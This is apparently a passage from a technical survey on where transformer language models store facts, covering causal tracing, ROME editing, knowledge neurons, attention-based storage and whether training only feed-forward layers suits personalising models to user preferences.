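$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

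| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The key (0, 1) is orthogonal to the edited key, so its output doesn't change. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key, so its output changes by 0.6 times the change at $k_*$. If (1, 0) stood for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for another tower in Seattle, the edit would also partly change the stored location of that tower.

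For a general $C$, the fraction of the change that reaches another key $k$ is $(k_*^\top C^{-1} k)/(k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*)$. Directions that are strongly active on ordinary text therefore receive less of the change. Suppose $k_* = (1, 1)$. If $C$ is the identity, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) each receive half of the change. If the first unit's average squared activation is nine times the second's, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, then (1, 0) receives a tenth of the change and (0, 1) receives nine tenths. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text.

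They computed $k_*$ by averaging the activations at the last subject token over several random opening texts. They used gradient descent to find $v_*$, a layer output that makes the rest of the model answer "Paris" to the question, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". The new value thus depends on how the later layers, including attention, respond to it.

They tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts that they compiled for the purpose. A good edit should make the false answer more probable than the true one, also in paraphrases of the question, and should leave similar subjects alone. After moving the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, the Louvre should still be there. On 7,500 of these edits, GPT-2 XL gave the desired ranking in the following percentages of cases:

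| Edit | Edited question | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one down-projection | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The knowledge-neuron edit barely worked here. ROME was the only method in the table that did well on all three measures, and it did about as well on GPT-J. Its edits also affected what the model wrote when generating free text. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Human judges found text generated after ROME edits more consistent with the new fact than text generated after limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

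Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer and at different token positions. It worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and generalisation peaked at layer 18. Because this was close to the peak in the traces, they took it as confirmation that these layers store the facts. Later work disputes that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. The table also doesn't compare kinds of layer, since both fine-tuning baselines, like ROME, changed only a feed-forward matrix. In a separate experiment, Meng and colleagues edited late attention layers, and the model then tended to repeat the new answer without generalising.

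ROME also changes only one fact in one direction, so editing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer when asked which landmark Seattle is known for. Meng and colleagues did not examine logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. The method needs a subject whose last token supplies $k_*$, and a preference for short answers has no such subject.

ROME is no longer a practical tool, but *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) lists MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit as later methods that build on its assumptions about where models store facts. Before applying these methods to a two-layer toy model, the study repeated causal tracing on it and found the higher scores in the first feed-forward layer.

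### Enrichment and extraction

Meng and colleagues treated late attention as a copying step. Geva, Bastings and colleagues examined that step in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They tested each model on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

The first experiment blocked attention from the last position to other positions, over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and the effect was largest in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation (such as "is owned by") therefore reaches the last position before information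 about the subject does.

Geva and colleagues decoded the residual stream at the last subject token into its 50 top-ranked words and counted how many occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of words found in those paragraphs rose through the layers to almost 50%, compared with 4% for the average embedding of the subject's tokens. When they set the feed-forward outputs of ten consecutive early layers to zero, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

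They call this process subject enrichment. In these models, a position receives information only from earlier positions, so if the question follows the subject, the representation of "Beats Music" cannot depend on the question. The feed-forward layers can only add many attributes at once, and a later step has to select the right one. The measure is rough, though, because words that occur near a subject on Wikipedia need not be facts about it. The top words for "Iron Man" also included "3" and "2".

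Attention layers do most of the selecting. In 68% of the questions, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31% for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own representation, so the attention layers were not just passing on the subject's top word. Selection also depended on enrichment, since attention extracted the answer up to 50% less often when it read an early version of the subject's representation.

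Geva and colleagues then looked for facts in the attention weights. If $W_{VO}$ is the product of a head's value and output matrices and $E$ is the matrix of token embeddings, then

$$G = E^\top W_{VO} E$$

gives, in the row for a token, how strongly the head promotes each other token when it reads that one. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, some head had the right answer among its ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, and some heads held hundreds. The calculation applies the head to plain embeddings, while in a real run the head reads the enriched representation, so it only approximates what the head does. It is still direct evidence that attention weights hold part of the model's factual knowledge.

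The roles of feed-forward and attention layers may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early feed-forward layers in GPT-based models but finds that Qwen-based models concentrate factual associations more in attention. Most of the classic experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have ungated feed-forward layers, so the results are weaker evidence about current open models than the number of experiments suggests.

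### How many facts a feed-forward layer can store

Mathematics provides a different kind of evidence. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked how many weights a feed-forward layer needs to store a given number of facts, and constructed a layer that stores them without training.

In their definition, a fact links a key vector $k_i$ to a value vector $v_i$. A layer stores a set of facts if its output for each key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any wrong one. This is the same as the right token getting the highest score. The margin is the smallest gap between the right value's dot product and a wrong value's across the whole set.

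If each of $F$ keys can have any of $F$ values, there are $F^F$ possible sets of facts, and a layer that can store any of them needs at least $\log_2 F^F = F \log_2 F$ bits. For 1,024 facts, that is 10,240 bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to $F \log F$.

The constructed layer is a gated one without the SiLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx), \qquad B = \sum_{i=1}^{F} v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top, \qquad \phi(k) = Ak \odot Gk.$$

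The up-projection $A$ and the gate $G$ are random. The down-projection $B$ stores each fact as the outer product of its value $v_i$ and the activation pattern $\phi(k_i)$ of its key. For an input $z$, the output is the sum of the values, each weighted by $\phi(k_i) \cdot \phi(z)$, which is on average proportional to $(k_i \cdot z)^2$. Squaring reduces interference. If two keys of length 1 have a dot product of 0.2, a query with one gives the other's value a relative weight of 0.04, compared with 0.2 in a purely linear memory.

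Garcia and colleagues prove that, for keys and values that point evenly in all directions, the margin $\gamma$ satisfies

$$\gamma \ge 1 - c\,\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}},$$

where $m$ is the number of hidden units, $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $c$ is a constant. The margin is positive once $md$ exceeds $c^2 F \log F$. The number of weights is proportional to $md$, so it needs to grow only as fast as $F \log F$, the rate of the lower limit. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 facts, for example, takes about 2.2 times as many weights.

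The construction is optimal in how its number of weights grows with the number of facts, counting weights as real numbers. With finite precision, the total number of bits has an extra logarithmic factor. The construction also needs more weights when keys or values cluster together, as they do in real models. Even the most efficient version needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as a layer trained by gradient descent on the same facts, so trained layers presumably use a better scheme.

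Garcia and colleagues argue that assigning facts to individual units, as in the knowledge-neuron picture, uses the weights less efficiently than their construction, in which every fact uses nearly all the hidden units. Their construction is closer to ROME's view of the layer as one shared memory, and it is another reason to expect that changing the weights for one fact can affect others.

They also prove that one can rewrite any feed-forward layer as a memory of its own inputs and outputs if a matrix of average products of activations, the counterpart of ROME's $C$, is invertible. This holds whether or not the inputs relate to facts, so the proof, like the identity of Irie and colleagues, does not establish what a trained layer has stored.

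Garcia and colleagues tested the construction in a single transformer block on a synthetic task. The input contains a key token among random distractor tokens, and the model has to output the key's value at the end. Attention has to find the key, but its output is never exactly $k_i$. A feed-forward layer that stores every fact for exact keys can still fail on these noisy inputs if its margin is too small. If the noise stays below a certain bound, the block can also store $F$ facts with a number of feed-forward weights proportional to $F \log F$.

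Garcia and colleagues also edited another one-block model, which had learned who wrote which books, by replacing its whole feed-forward layer with one that held revised facts. With 10% of the facts changed, the edit scored 0.999 on a measure that combines edit success, paraphrases and unchanged facts, while AlphaEdit, the best competing editor, scored 0.550. The model's perplexity on other text rose by only 2%. This success is less surprising because they had deliberately put the original facts into a frozen feed-forward layer and trained the rest of the model around it.

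The proofs cover a single feed-forward layer or a single block. Garcia and colleagues leave open how the result extends to pretrained models, where a fact could be stored across dozens of layers. A proof that feed-forward layers can store facts efficiently is also not evidence that attention cannot.

### Where fine-tuning puts a new fact

The experiments on trained models described so far all concern facts from pretraining. Where fine-tuning stores new information is more relevant to adapting a model. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (2025), Nief, Richardson and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B, a Gemma model and a Llama 3 model, all of roughly similar size, on invented facts. The main dataset contained 1,000 made-up films with real actors, in several article and question formats. A test prompt names one actor but no film, and the model has to name the co-star.

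Their method, dynamic weight grafting, runs a pretrained model but swaps in the fine-tuned weights for chosen components at chosen token positions. In activation patching, replacing the residual stream also replaces everything that earlier layers have added to it. A grafted component instead takes the current run's activations as input and adds its own output, which shows what its new weights contribute.

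They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's top five. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token restored nearly the full accuracy in all four models. Using them everywhere except those two places restored almost none of it. This fits the 2023 account, in which the model adds information to its representation of the subject and extracts the answer at the end.

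But sometimes fine-tuned weights in only one of the two places were enough. In Gemma, using them only at the last token gave 53% accuracy, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. In that case the new fact cannot have come from enrichment, because the pretrained weights that processed the actor's name had never been trained on it. Nief and colleagues call this second route "recall". It was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia. In GPT-2 XL, the enrichment route alone reached 28% accuracy.

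Nief and colleagues used a known weakness of language models to find the components responsible for recall. A model that has learned that Werner Herzog starred with Nicolas Cage often cannot name Herzog when the prompt starts with Cage. They trained one model on each pair of actors in one order and another on both orders, so both models learned the same task and names. They then moved components from the second model into the first at the last token.

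In Gemma and Llama 3, the feed-forward layers and the attention output matrices, $W_O$, recovered nearly as much as all the attention and feed-forward weights. The feed-forward layers that mattered were mainly in the last quarter of the model, and good results required both their up-projections and their down-projections. Without the output matrices, accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3. The other attention weights made little difference, as long as they came from a model that had learned the same kind of task.

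The feed-forward layers thus carry much of a newly learned fact, but in these two models an attention matrix also carries a substantial part. The facts were synthetic and the sentences followed templates, so the proportions may differ for ordinary text. Fine-tuning could also change both attention and feed-forward weights, so the experiment does not show whether the feed-forward layers could have learned the facts alone.

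## Objections: finding a fact, storing it and changing it

Arguments for training particular layers often run together three claims: that the recall of a fact passes through certain layers, that the weights of those layers store the fact, and that changing those weights is the best way to change the fact. A toy model shows how these can come apart. It says where a landmark is, with a positive answer score meaning Seattle and a negative one Paris. Its residual stream contains the landmark's name, a scratch entry and the answer score. The last two start at zero, and four layers then process the stream in order:

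| Layer | What it does | Does recall pass through it? | Do its weights store the fact? | Can an edit there move only the Space Needle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 1 to the scratch entry for the Space Needle and −1 for the Eiffel Tower | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Adds three times the scratch entry to the answer score | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Does the same as layer 1 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Reads the name, but adds 0 to the answer score for every landmark | No | No | Yes |

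For the Space Needle, the answer score is 3. If noise hides the name, layer 1 adds nothing and the score stays at 0, but restoring the clean output of layer 2 brings it back to 3. But layer 2 contains only a multiplier that is the same for every landmark. Changing the multiplier to −3 would make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, but also the Eiffel Tower in Seattle. Layer 3 does hold the fact, but it writes to the scratch entry after layer 2 has read it, so neither tracing nor editing layer 3 affects the answer. Layer 4 plays no part in recall, but if an edit makes it add −6 for the Space Needle, the score becomes −3 and the model answers "Paris".

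### Comparing tracing and editing for each fact

Real models seem to have many layers like layer 4, judging by the results of *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). Meng and colleagues had averaged over many facts and found that causal tracing and ROME edits both worked best in similar layers. Hase and colleagues compared the two for each fact separately, mainly in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 652 CounterFact facts that the model completes correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, work well in layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J. But for many of the facts, the tracing effect peaked in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

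They gave each fact two scores at each layer, both of which equal 1 for complete success:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}, \qquad \text{rewrite score} = \frac{q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}}}{1 - q_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the true answer in the three runs of causal tracing, and $q$ is the probability of the new, false answer before and after the edit. Suppose noise lowers the true answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.10, and restoring five feed-forward layers raises it to 0.30. The tracing effect is then 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. If an edit raises the false answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.92, the rewrite score is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9.

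At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how easily it could be edited there was slightly negative, at −0.13, whereas it should be positive if tracing showed where to edit. It was close to zero at most other layers. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These two percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer's lower scores. But the result also holds on a harder measure of how well the edit carries over to paraphrases of the question. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in that measure, and tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points.

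Inserting a false fact might simply be too different from finding a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one or five feed-forward layers with a limit on how far each weight could move. One of their prompts asks where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located:

| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added to the explained variance, in points |
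|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false fact | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 |
| Reversing the trace | Make the answer that the model gives under noise more probable | 1.5 |
| Erasing the fact | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Amplifying the fact | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Forcing the fact | Make "Spain" more probable even though noise hides the university's name | 3.2 |

Forcing is the task most like causal tracing, since it has the same noisy input and goal, but it has little practical use. Even for forcing, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variance for the method with the 3.2-point gain. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of questions, and for a different way of locating facts, which sets activations to zero. They also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so they cannot be explained just by every fact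 being spread so widely that any edit hits part of it.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. They did not test this explanation. One difficulty they point out is that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so one would expect it to matter where new information enters the stream.

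They argue that tracing measures where activations carry information about a fact, not where changing the weights would alter the answer. They do not conclude that tracing is useless. It drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. The study traced and edited only feed-forward layers, so it removes a reason for preferring one feed-forward layer to another but does not test whether feed-forward layers are better to edit than attention layers.

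Successful edits to attention are no better as evidence of where a model stores something. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) looked at truthfulness, which is closer to a preference than a single fact is. It picked 24 attention heads at random and searched for the best intervention on each. For five of them, intervening on that head alone worked as well as intervening on a set of 16 heads, although a probe did not predict truthfulness unusually well from the activations of any of the five. If an edit works equally well in five unrelated places, its success in one of them is little evidence that the model represents truthfulness there.

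### Knowledge or patterns of expression

A feed-forward unit can affect a factual answer without holding anything that counts as knowledge. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that these units hold "token expression patterns", regularities in which words go together. Their main test applied the methods for finding and editing facts to grammar. If the search for knowledge neurons finds units for grammar as easily as units for facts, finding them is not evidence of a special store of facts.

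They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, Dai and colleagues' method for locating facts found two units. It found one for 93% of the word pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that", and the other for every pair with "these" or "those". Both units were as sharply localised as the units for facts and were in the same topmost layers.

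When Niu and colleagues set the plural unit to zero, plural words such as "both" and "several" became less probable and most singular words became more probable. "Scattered" also became less probable. It has no grammatical number ("scattered rioting" is correct English) but usually occurs with plural nouns, so the unit seems to follow how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing the units also rarely changes the outcome. In the most affected set of sentences, it lowered BERT's accuracy only from 100% to 94.8%. Changing knowledge neurons often fails to change facts, too. In an earlier evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite, such edits gave the desired answer in 1.7% (GPT-J) to 47.9% (T5-XL) of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

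They also ran two new tests on ROME, in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. The edits changed the target answer in 96% to 100% of cases but carried over far less often to the reverse question or to synonyms. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

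The failure on reverse questions is weaker evidence than it appears, because models often fail in the same way on facts from ordinary training, as with Herzog and Cage. If transformers normally store facts as one-way links, an edit that changes only one direction has still changed a fact of the normal kind. The objection from synonyms is harder to answer. "Toothache" and "tooth pain" end in different tokens, so ROME computes different keys for them, which explains why the edit misses one. But the unedited model recommends a dentist for both, so it either holds two separate associations or brings the two phrases together somewhere the edit does not reach.

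Unlike the published causal traces for facts, the traces for grammar had no clear division between feed-forward layers at the subject and attention at the end of the prompt. The traces for many individual facts also lacked it, which suggests that the two-step account describes an average better than each case.

Niu and colleagues accept the tracing results but reject Hase and colleagues' conclusion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help to change its behaviour. They think editing fails because the methods change only feed-forward weights, and that understanding the whole circuit better, including attention, would allow better edits. They did not build such a method, so this remains a conjecture. The dispute is also partly about what "knowledge" means. The more important finding for training is that units in the same layers of BERT, some of them found by the same search, affect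 both grammar and facts. Feed-forward layers are therefore not a separate store of facts, and retraining them also affects how the model uses words.

### Facts in attention weights

An attention layer can store facts without any help from a feed-forward layer. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, gives an example with one head and six facts: where Astrid, Bernard and Colin were born and where they live. At the end of a prompt such as "Bernard lives in", the head gives equal weight to the person and the relation. Its value and output matrices turn each token into scores for the two possible answers:

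| Token | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

The output is the average of two rows. For "Bernard lives in", this is 1 for Malaysia and 2 for Singapore, so the answer is Singapore. For "Astrid born in", it is 0 and 1, so the answer is again Singapore. All six answers are correct, although the row for Astrid is empty and her answers depend entirely on the rows for the relations. Changing either her row to 3 and 0 or the row for "born in" to 2 and 0 moves her birthplace to Malaysia. Both edits leave the other five answers unchanged, so even here it is hard to say which weights hold the fact.

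Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, extend this to large numbers of facts. They consider a single transformer block that has to find a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among random noise tokens and then give the answer. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations there are $SR$ facts. They prove that the block can answer every question correctly in either of two ways:

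- The attention weights can store the facts. The heads pick out the subject and the relation, and the value and output matrices map each of them to all the answers that it could have. "France" promotes Paris and the name of the French president, while "capital" promotes every capital. Only Paris gets support from both.
- The feed-forward weights can store the facts. Attention then just passes on the sum of the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the feed-forward layer maps this sum to Paris.

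With $H$ heads of width $d_h$, a residual stream of width $d$ and $m$ hidden units, the block has $4Hdd_h$ attention weights and $2md$ feed-forward weights. If the residual stream is wide enough, it is enough for either number to grow in proportion to $SR$, up to logarithmic factors. In both cases $Hd_h$ must also grow roughly with $S + R$, because attention has to pick out the right tokens wherever the facts are stored. This task therefore requires attention but not a feed-forward layer.

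Nichani and colleagues confirmed the trade-off by training one-block models on 1,024 facts. Models with fewer feed-forward weights still reached nearly 100% accuracy if they had more attention weights, as long as attention stayed above its minimum size. They also proved that gradient descent learns the task in a simplified model that has only attention, so attention can learn to store facts without a hand-built construction. Partway through training, this model uses only the relation and would answer a question about the capital of France with an arbitrary capital.

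The theory establishes what attention can store, but Nichani and colleagues leave open where a pretrained model stores its facts. Other theoretical work assigns the roles differently. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) constructed a two-layer model that uses attention for patterns that repeat within the prompt, and the feed-forward layer for general knowledge of which token tends to follow which.

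In tests on 100 facts in each of several real models, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. In Llama-3.2-1B, as in GPT-2 XL, the largest effects were in early feed-forward layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and in a DeepSeek model of the same size based on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs helped more, especially around the fourth layer. In a second test, however, restoring the activations while keeping the early attention outputs corrupted barely reduced the recovery, which would suggest that those outputs are sufficient for recall but not necessary. The study attributes this result to the test's failure to suppress attention properly, and relies instead on a third test, which set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero. In that test, attention again had the larger role in the Qwen-based models.

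Even so, early attention may only assemble the subject. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a circuit in which attention first groups the tokens of a name, and a later attention layer selects the attribute requested in the prompt. The paper acknowledges that its evidence from attention patterns is purely correlational. But if Qwen depends heavily on such grouping, restoring early attention would bring back the answer even if the attention weights contained no facts. The Qwen result is therefore better evidence about how the model recalls facts than about where it stores them. The experiments that examined the weights themselves are stronger evidence that attention stores facts. Geva and colleagues could read some answers directly from the matrices of attention heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and new facts in Gemma and Llama 3 depended partly on the attention output matrices.

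Recall also extends over many layers. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that numerical facts can be read from the activations of intermediate layers, well before later layers turn them into words. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, this finding shows the depth by which the information is present, but not which layer's weights supplied it.

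### Models without feed-forward layers

A more drastic test is to train models that have no feed-forward layers at all. Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, did this with models of 6 to 87 million parameters. Removing the feed-forward layers also makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, so they compared their main attention-only model, which has 20 blocks and 24 million parameters, with three standard models:

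| What the standard model has in common with it | Blocks | Parameters | Extra loss of the attention-only model, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 4 | 24 million | 0.0055 |
| Training compute | 9 | 43 million | 0.263 |
| Depth | 20 | 87 million | 0.470 |

A loss in nats is a natural logarithm, so a gap of 0.470 means the standard model gives the correct next token about 1.6 times as much probability on average. When the models have equal numbers of parameters, the advantage is only about 0.6%. That figure comes from two pairs of training runs that agreed closely. In a third pair, the standard model became unstable near the end and finished behind. So most of what feed-forward layers contribute at this size seems to come from their number of weights, and extra attention layers can replace these layers, though at about twice the compute per token.

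Ndubuaku and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to recall from the weights, but their evidence on facts is mixed. Their training data consisted of synthetic questions with reasoning and answers, and they predicted that the attention-only model would do worst on memorised answers. By the end of training, it was slightly ahead on those answers and behind only on the text of the questions, where the preceding words give little help in predicting the next. Both models had already seen nearly all of these texts in training, so the comparison tests how well they retained them. A revised prediction was more accurate. They expected a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats on educational web pages, which depend more on knowledge from the weights, and measured 0.040.

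The benchmark results are also hard to interpret. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the standard model with the same number of parameters scored 13.4% and the attention-only model 11.1%. On SciQ, a set of science questions with a supporting passage, the attention-only model led by 74.2% to 66.1%. These scores don't clearly show a division between recalling information and using what is in the text, because the standard model with 87 million parameters also scored only 11.1% on LAMBADA, and the order reversed when both kinds of model were trained on web pages. Every model performed at chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the study has no working test of general factual recall.

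Changes in the weights during training suggest where attention-only models store what they learn. Ndubuaku and colleagues tracked each matrix's stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which it acts strongly. The stable rank of the query matrices settled within the first quarter of training. In standard models, the stable rank of the down-projection kept rising for much longer, and in attention-only models that of the attention output matrix did so instead. This rise is consistent with the matrix accumulating facts, but it does not show what the matrix stores.

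A model trained without feed-forward layers also cannot show how a standard model splits fact storage between attention and feed-forward layers, since training may favour the feed-forward layers whenever they are available. According to the study, the gap is likely to be wider in larger models trained on text with more facts.

### What remains of the thesis

Garcia and colleagues still describe the work on probing and editing as strong evidence that feed-forward layers are "a locus of factual storage". This is consistent with the objections if "a locus" means one location among several. In the GPT and Llama models that researchers have examined most closely, feed-forward weights hold a substantial part of what the model needs to complete factual associations. This information is spread over many layers, which also store grammar and other patterns of wording. Attention weights hold some of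 the facts too, possibly more in Qwen, and nobody has measured the proportions in a large current model.

The claim about changing facts has held up less well. ROME can change a factual answer by editing feed-forward weights. But it succeeds at almost any depth, whether or not tracing locates the fact there, so knowing where a model recalls a fact is not enough to know which weights to train.

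## The argument for training only feed-forward layers on preferences

Several methods for adapting a model to one person take their choice of weights, directly or indirectly, from the research on facts. Written out in full, the argument behind this choice is:

1. Feed-forward weights store factual associations.
2. Models store preferences in the same way as factual associations.
3. Training the weights that store something changes it more directly, and with less harm elsewhere, than training other weights.

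If all of this is true, training only the feed-forward weights targets preferences. But attention weights seem to store some facts too, so the same argument gives some reason to train them as well. Training the weights where something is stored may also have no advantage. For facts, at least, Hase and colleagues found that editing the layers identified by tracing worked no better than editing others. The argument also assumes that what holds for facts holds for preferences, and the methods below mostly rely on that assumption.

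Feed-forward-only training could still work if the argument fails, simply because it trains most of the weights in each block.

### What "targets" should mean

A method can work without targeting anything. To say that feed-forward-only training targets a preference, one would want it to pass three tests:

1. It suffices. The model follows the preference after training, including on questions unlike those in the training data.
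2. Other weights do not do as well. Attention-only training on the same data, with about as many trainable weights, gives a worse result.
3. Little else changes. The model keeps its knowledge and skills, and does not apply the preference where it shouldn't.

Suppose that feed-forward-only training raises a model's share of suitably short answers from 40% to 80% and lowers its maths test score by one point. If attention-only training gives the same results, feed-forward-only training suffices and does little harm, but the preference has no special connection to the feed-forward layers. If attention-only training reaches only 60% and lowers the maths score by half a point, the smaller drop may just mean that it changed the model less. A fair comparison of side effects therefore needs models that follow the preference equally well.

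Full fine-tuning can't stand in for the attention-only control, because it trains the feed-forward weights too. Prompting can't either, because it trains nothing.

### Facts about a person, manners of answering, and rankings

The word "preference" covers things that differ in what a model has to learn:

| What the model learns | Example | Possible training data | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
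| A fact about a person | She is vegetarian | The statement itself | Questions about food |
| A manner of answering | Brief and formal | Answers written that way | Almost every answer |
| A ranking learned from comparisons | Helpful answers over evasive ones | Pairs of answers, one of them preferred | Whenever several answers are possible |

The vegetarian's diet fits the form of a factual association, with a subject (her), a relation (diet) and an object (vegetarian). A model could plausibly store it the way it stores any other new fact. In Nief and colleagues' experiments on invented films, models stored new facts in feed-forward layers together with some attention matrices. But to suggest a dinner, the model has to recall the diet, connect it to the request and know which dishes contain meat.

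Unlike a fact edited with ROME, a preference for brief answers has no subject. A feed-forward layer could still implement it, for example with a hidden unit that fires on nearly every input and adds a direction that makes short answers more likely. An attention head could add the same direction. The logic of fact editing does not carry over, because ROME's formula protects ordinary text from the edit, whereas someone who wants brief answers wants ordinary answers to change. The third test then has to check whether a shorter answer about inflation is still correct, since the wording is supposed to change.

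A comparison specifies even less than an edit to a fact, because it only ranks two answers without giving the answer the model should produce. DPO, for instance, can satisfy a comparison while making both answers less probable. Comparisons also don't record why the person chose as they did. Someone who picks a helpful answer over an evasive one may have chosen it for its length.

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) tried to recover such reasons from Chatbot Arena, a dataset in which people compared answers from two models. They kept 18,319 English comparisons with a single question and a clear winner, and had GPT-4o suggest why the person had preferred the winning answer. This gave 4,469 differently worded preferences. They grouped similar ones and dropped rare groups, which left 21 categories covering over 89% of the 4,469.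 Most comparisons had two categories, and the most common were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

GPT-4o guessed these reasons after the fact, although in a check with 50 human raters, they selected its reason more than 70% of the time. People also have little occasion to reveal their diet or job in a single question, so the data probably underrepresent facts about the person. Still, if these categories are roughly right, ordinary comparison data mostly reflect how an answer is written and how good it is. Accuracy is a partial exception, since training on it could change what the model treats as true. If training only the feed-forward layers on this mixture succeeded, that would not show which of these things the layers had learned.

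### A peanut allergy as an edit

The most literal way to treat preferences as facts is to write them into the model with a fact editor. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* and call the approach Personalization Editing. They build on Meng and colleagues' work on editing rather than on the 2020 key-value paper. They represent a preference as a subject, a relation and an object, and replace the object with a personal one, so that the model answers "What's my hobby?" with "cycling". Ideally, the edited model gives the personal answer to every question the preference affects and exactly its old answer to everything else.

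One of their test cases shows how difficult this is. A person with a severe peanut allergy is going to Thailand and asks for authentic Thai restaurants. To answer well, the model must recall the allergy, see that it matters for restaurants, know that Thai cooking often uses peanuts, and then change its suggestions or add a warning. Only the allergy is new information, and the rest depends on general knowledge and the ability to apply it.

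Huang and colleagues turn the case into an edit with the subject "restaurants" and the target "peanut-free", which mentions neither the person nor the allergy. The edit adds a rule about restaurants. This suits an editor like ROME, because the word "restaurants" is in the question and can supply the key. But the rule may not help when the same person asks what to eat on the flight, and it might also apply when she asks for restaurants for a colleague who has no allergy. Storing "allergic to peanuts" as a fact about her would be more general, but the model would then have to connect the allergy to restaurants by itself.

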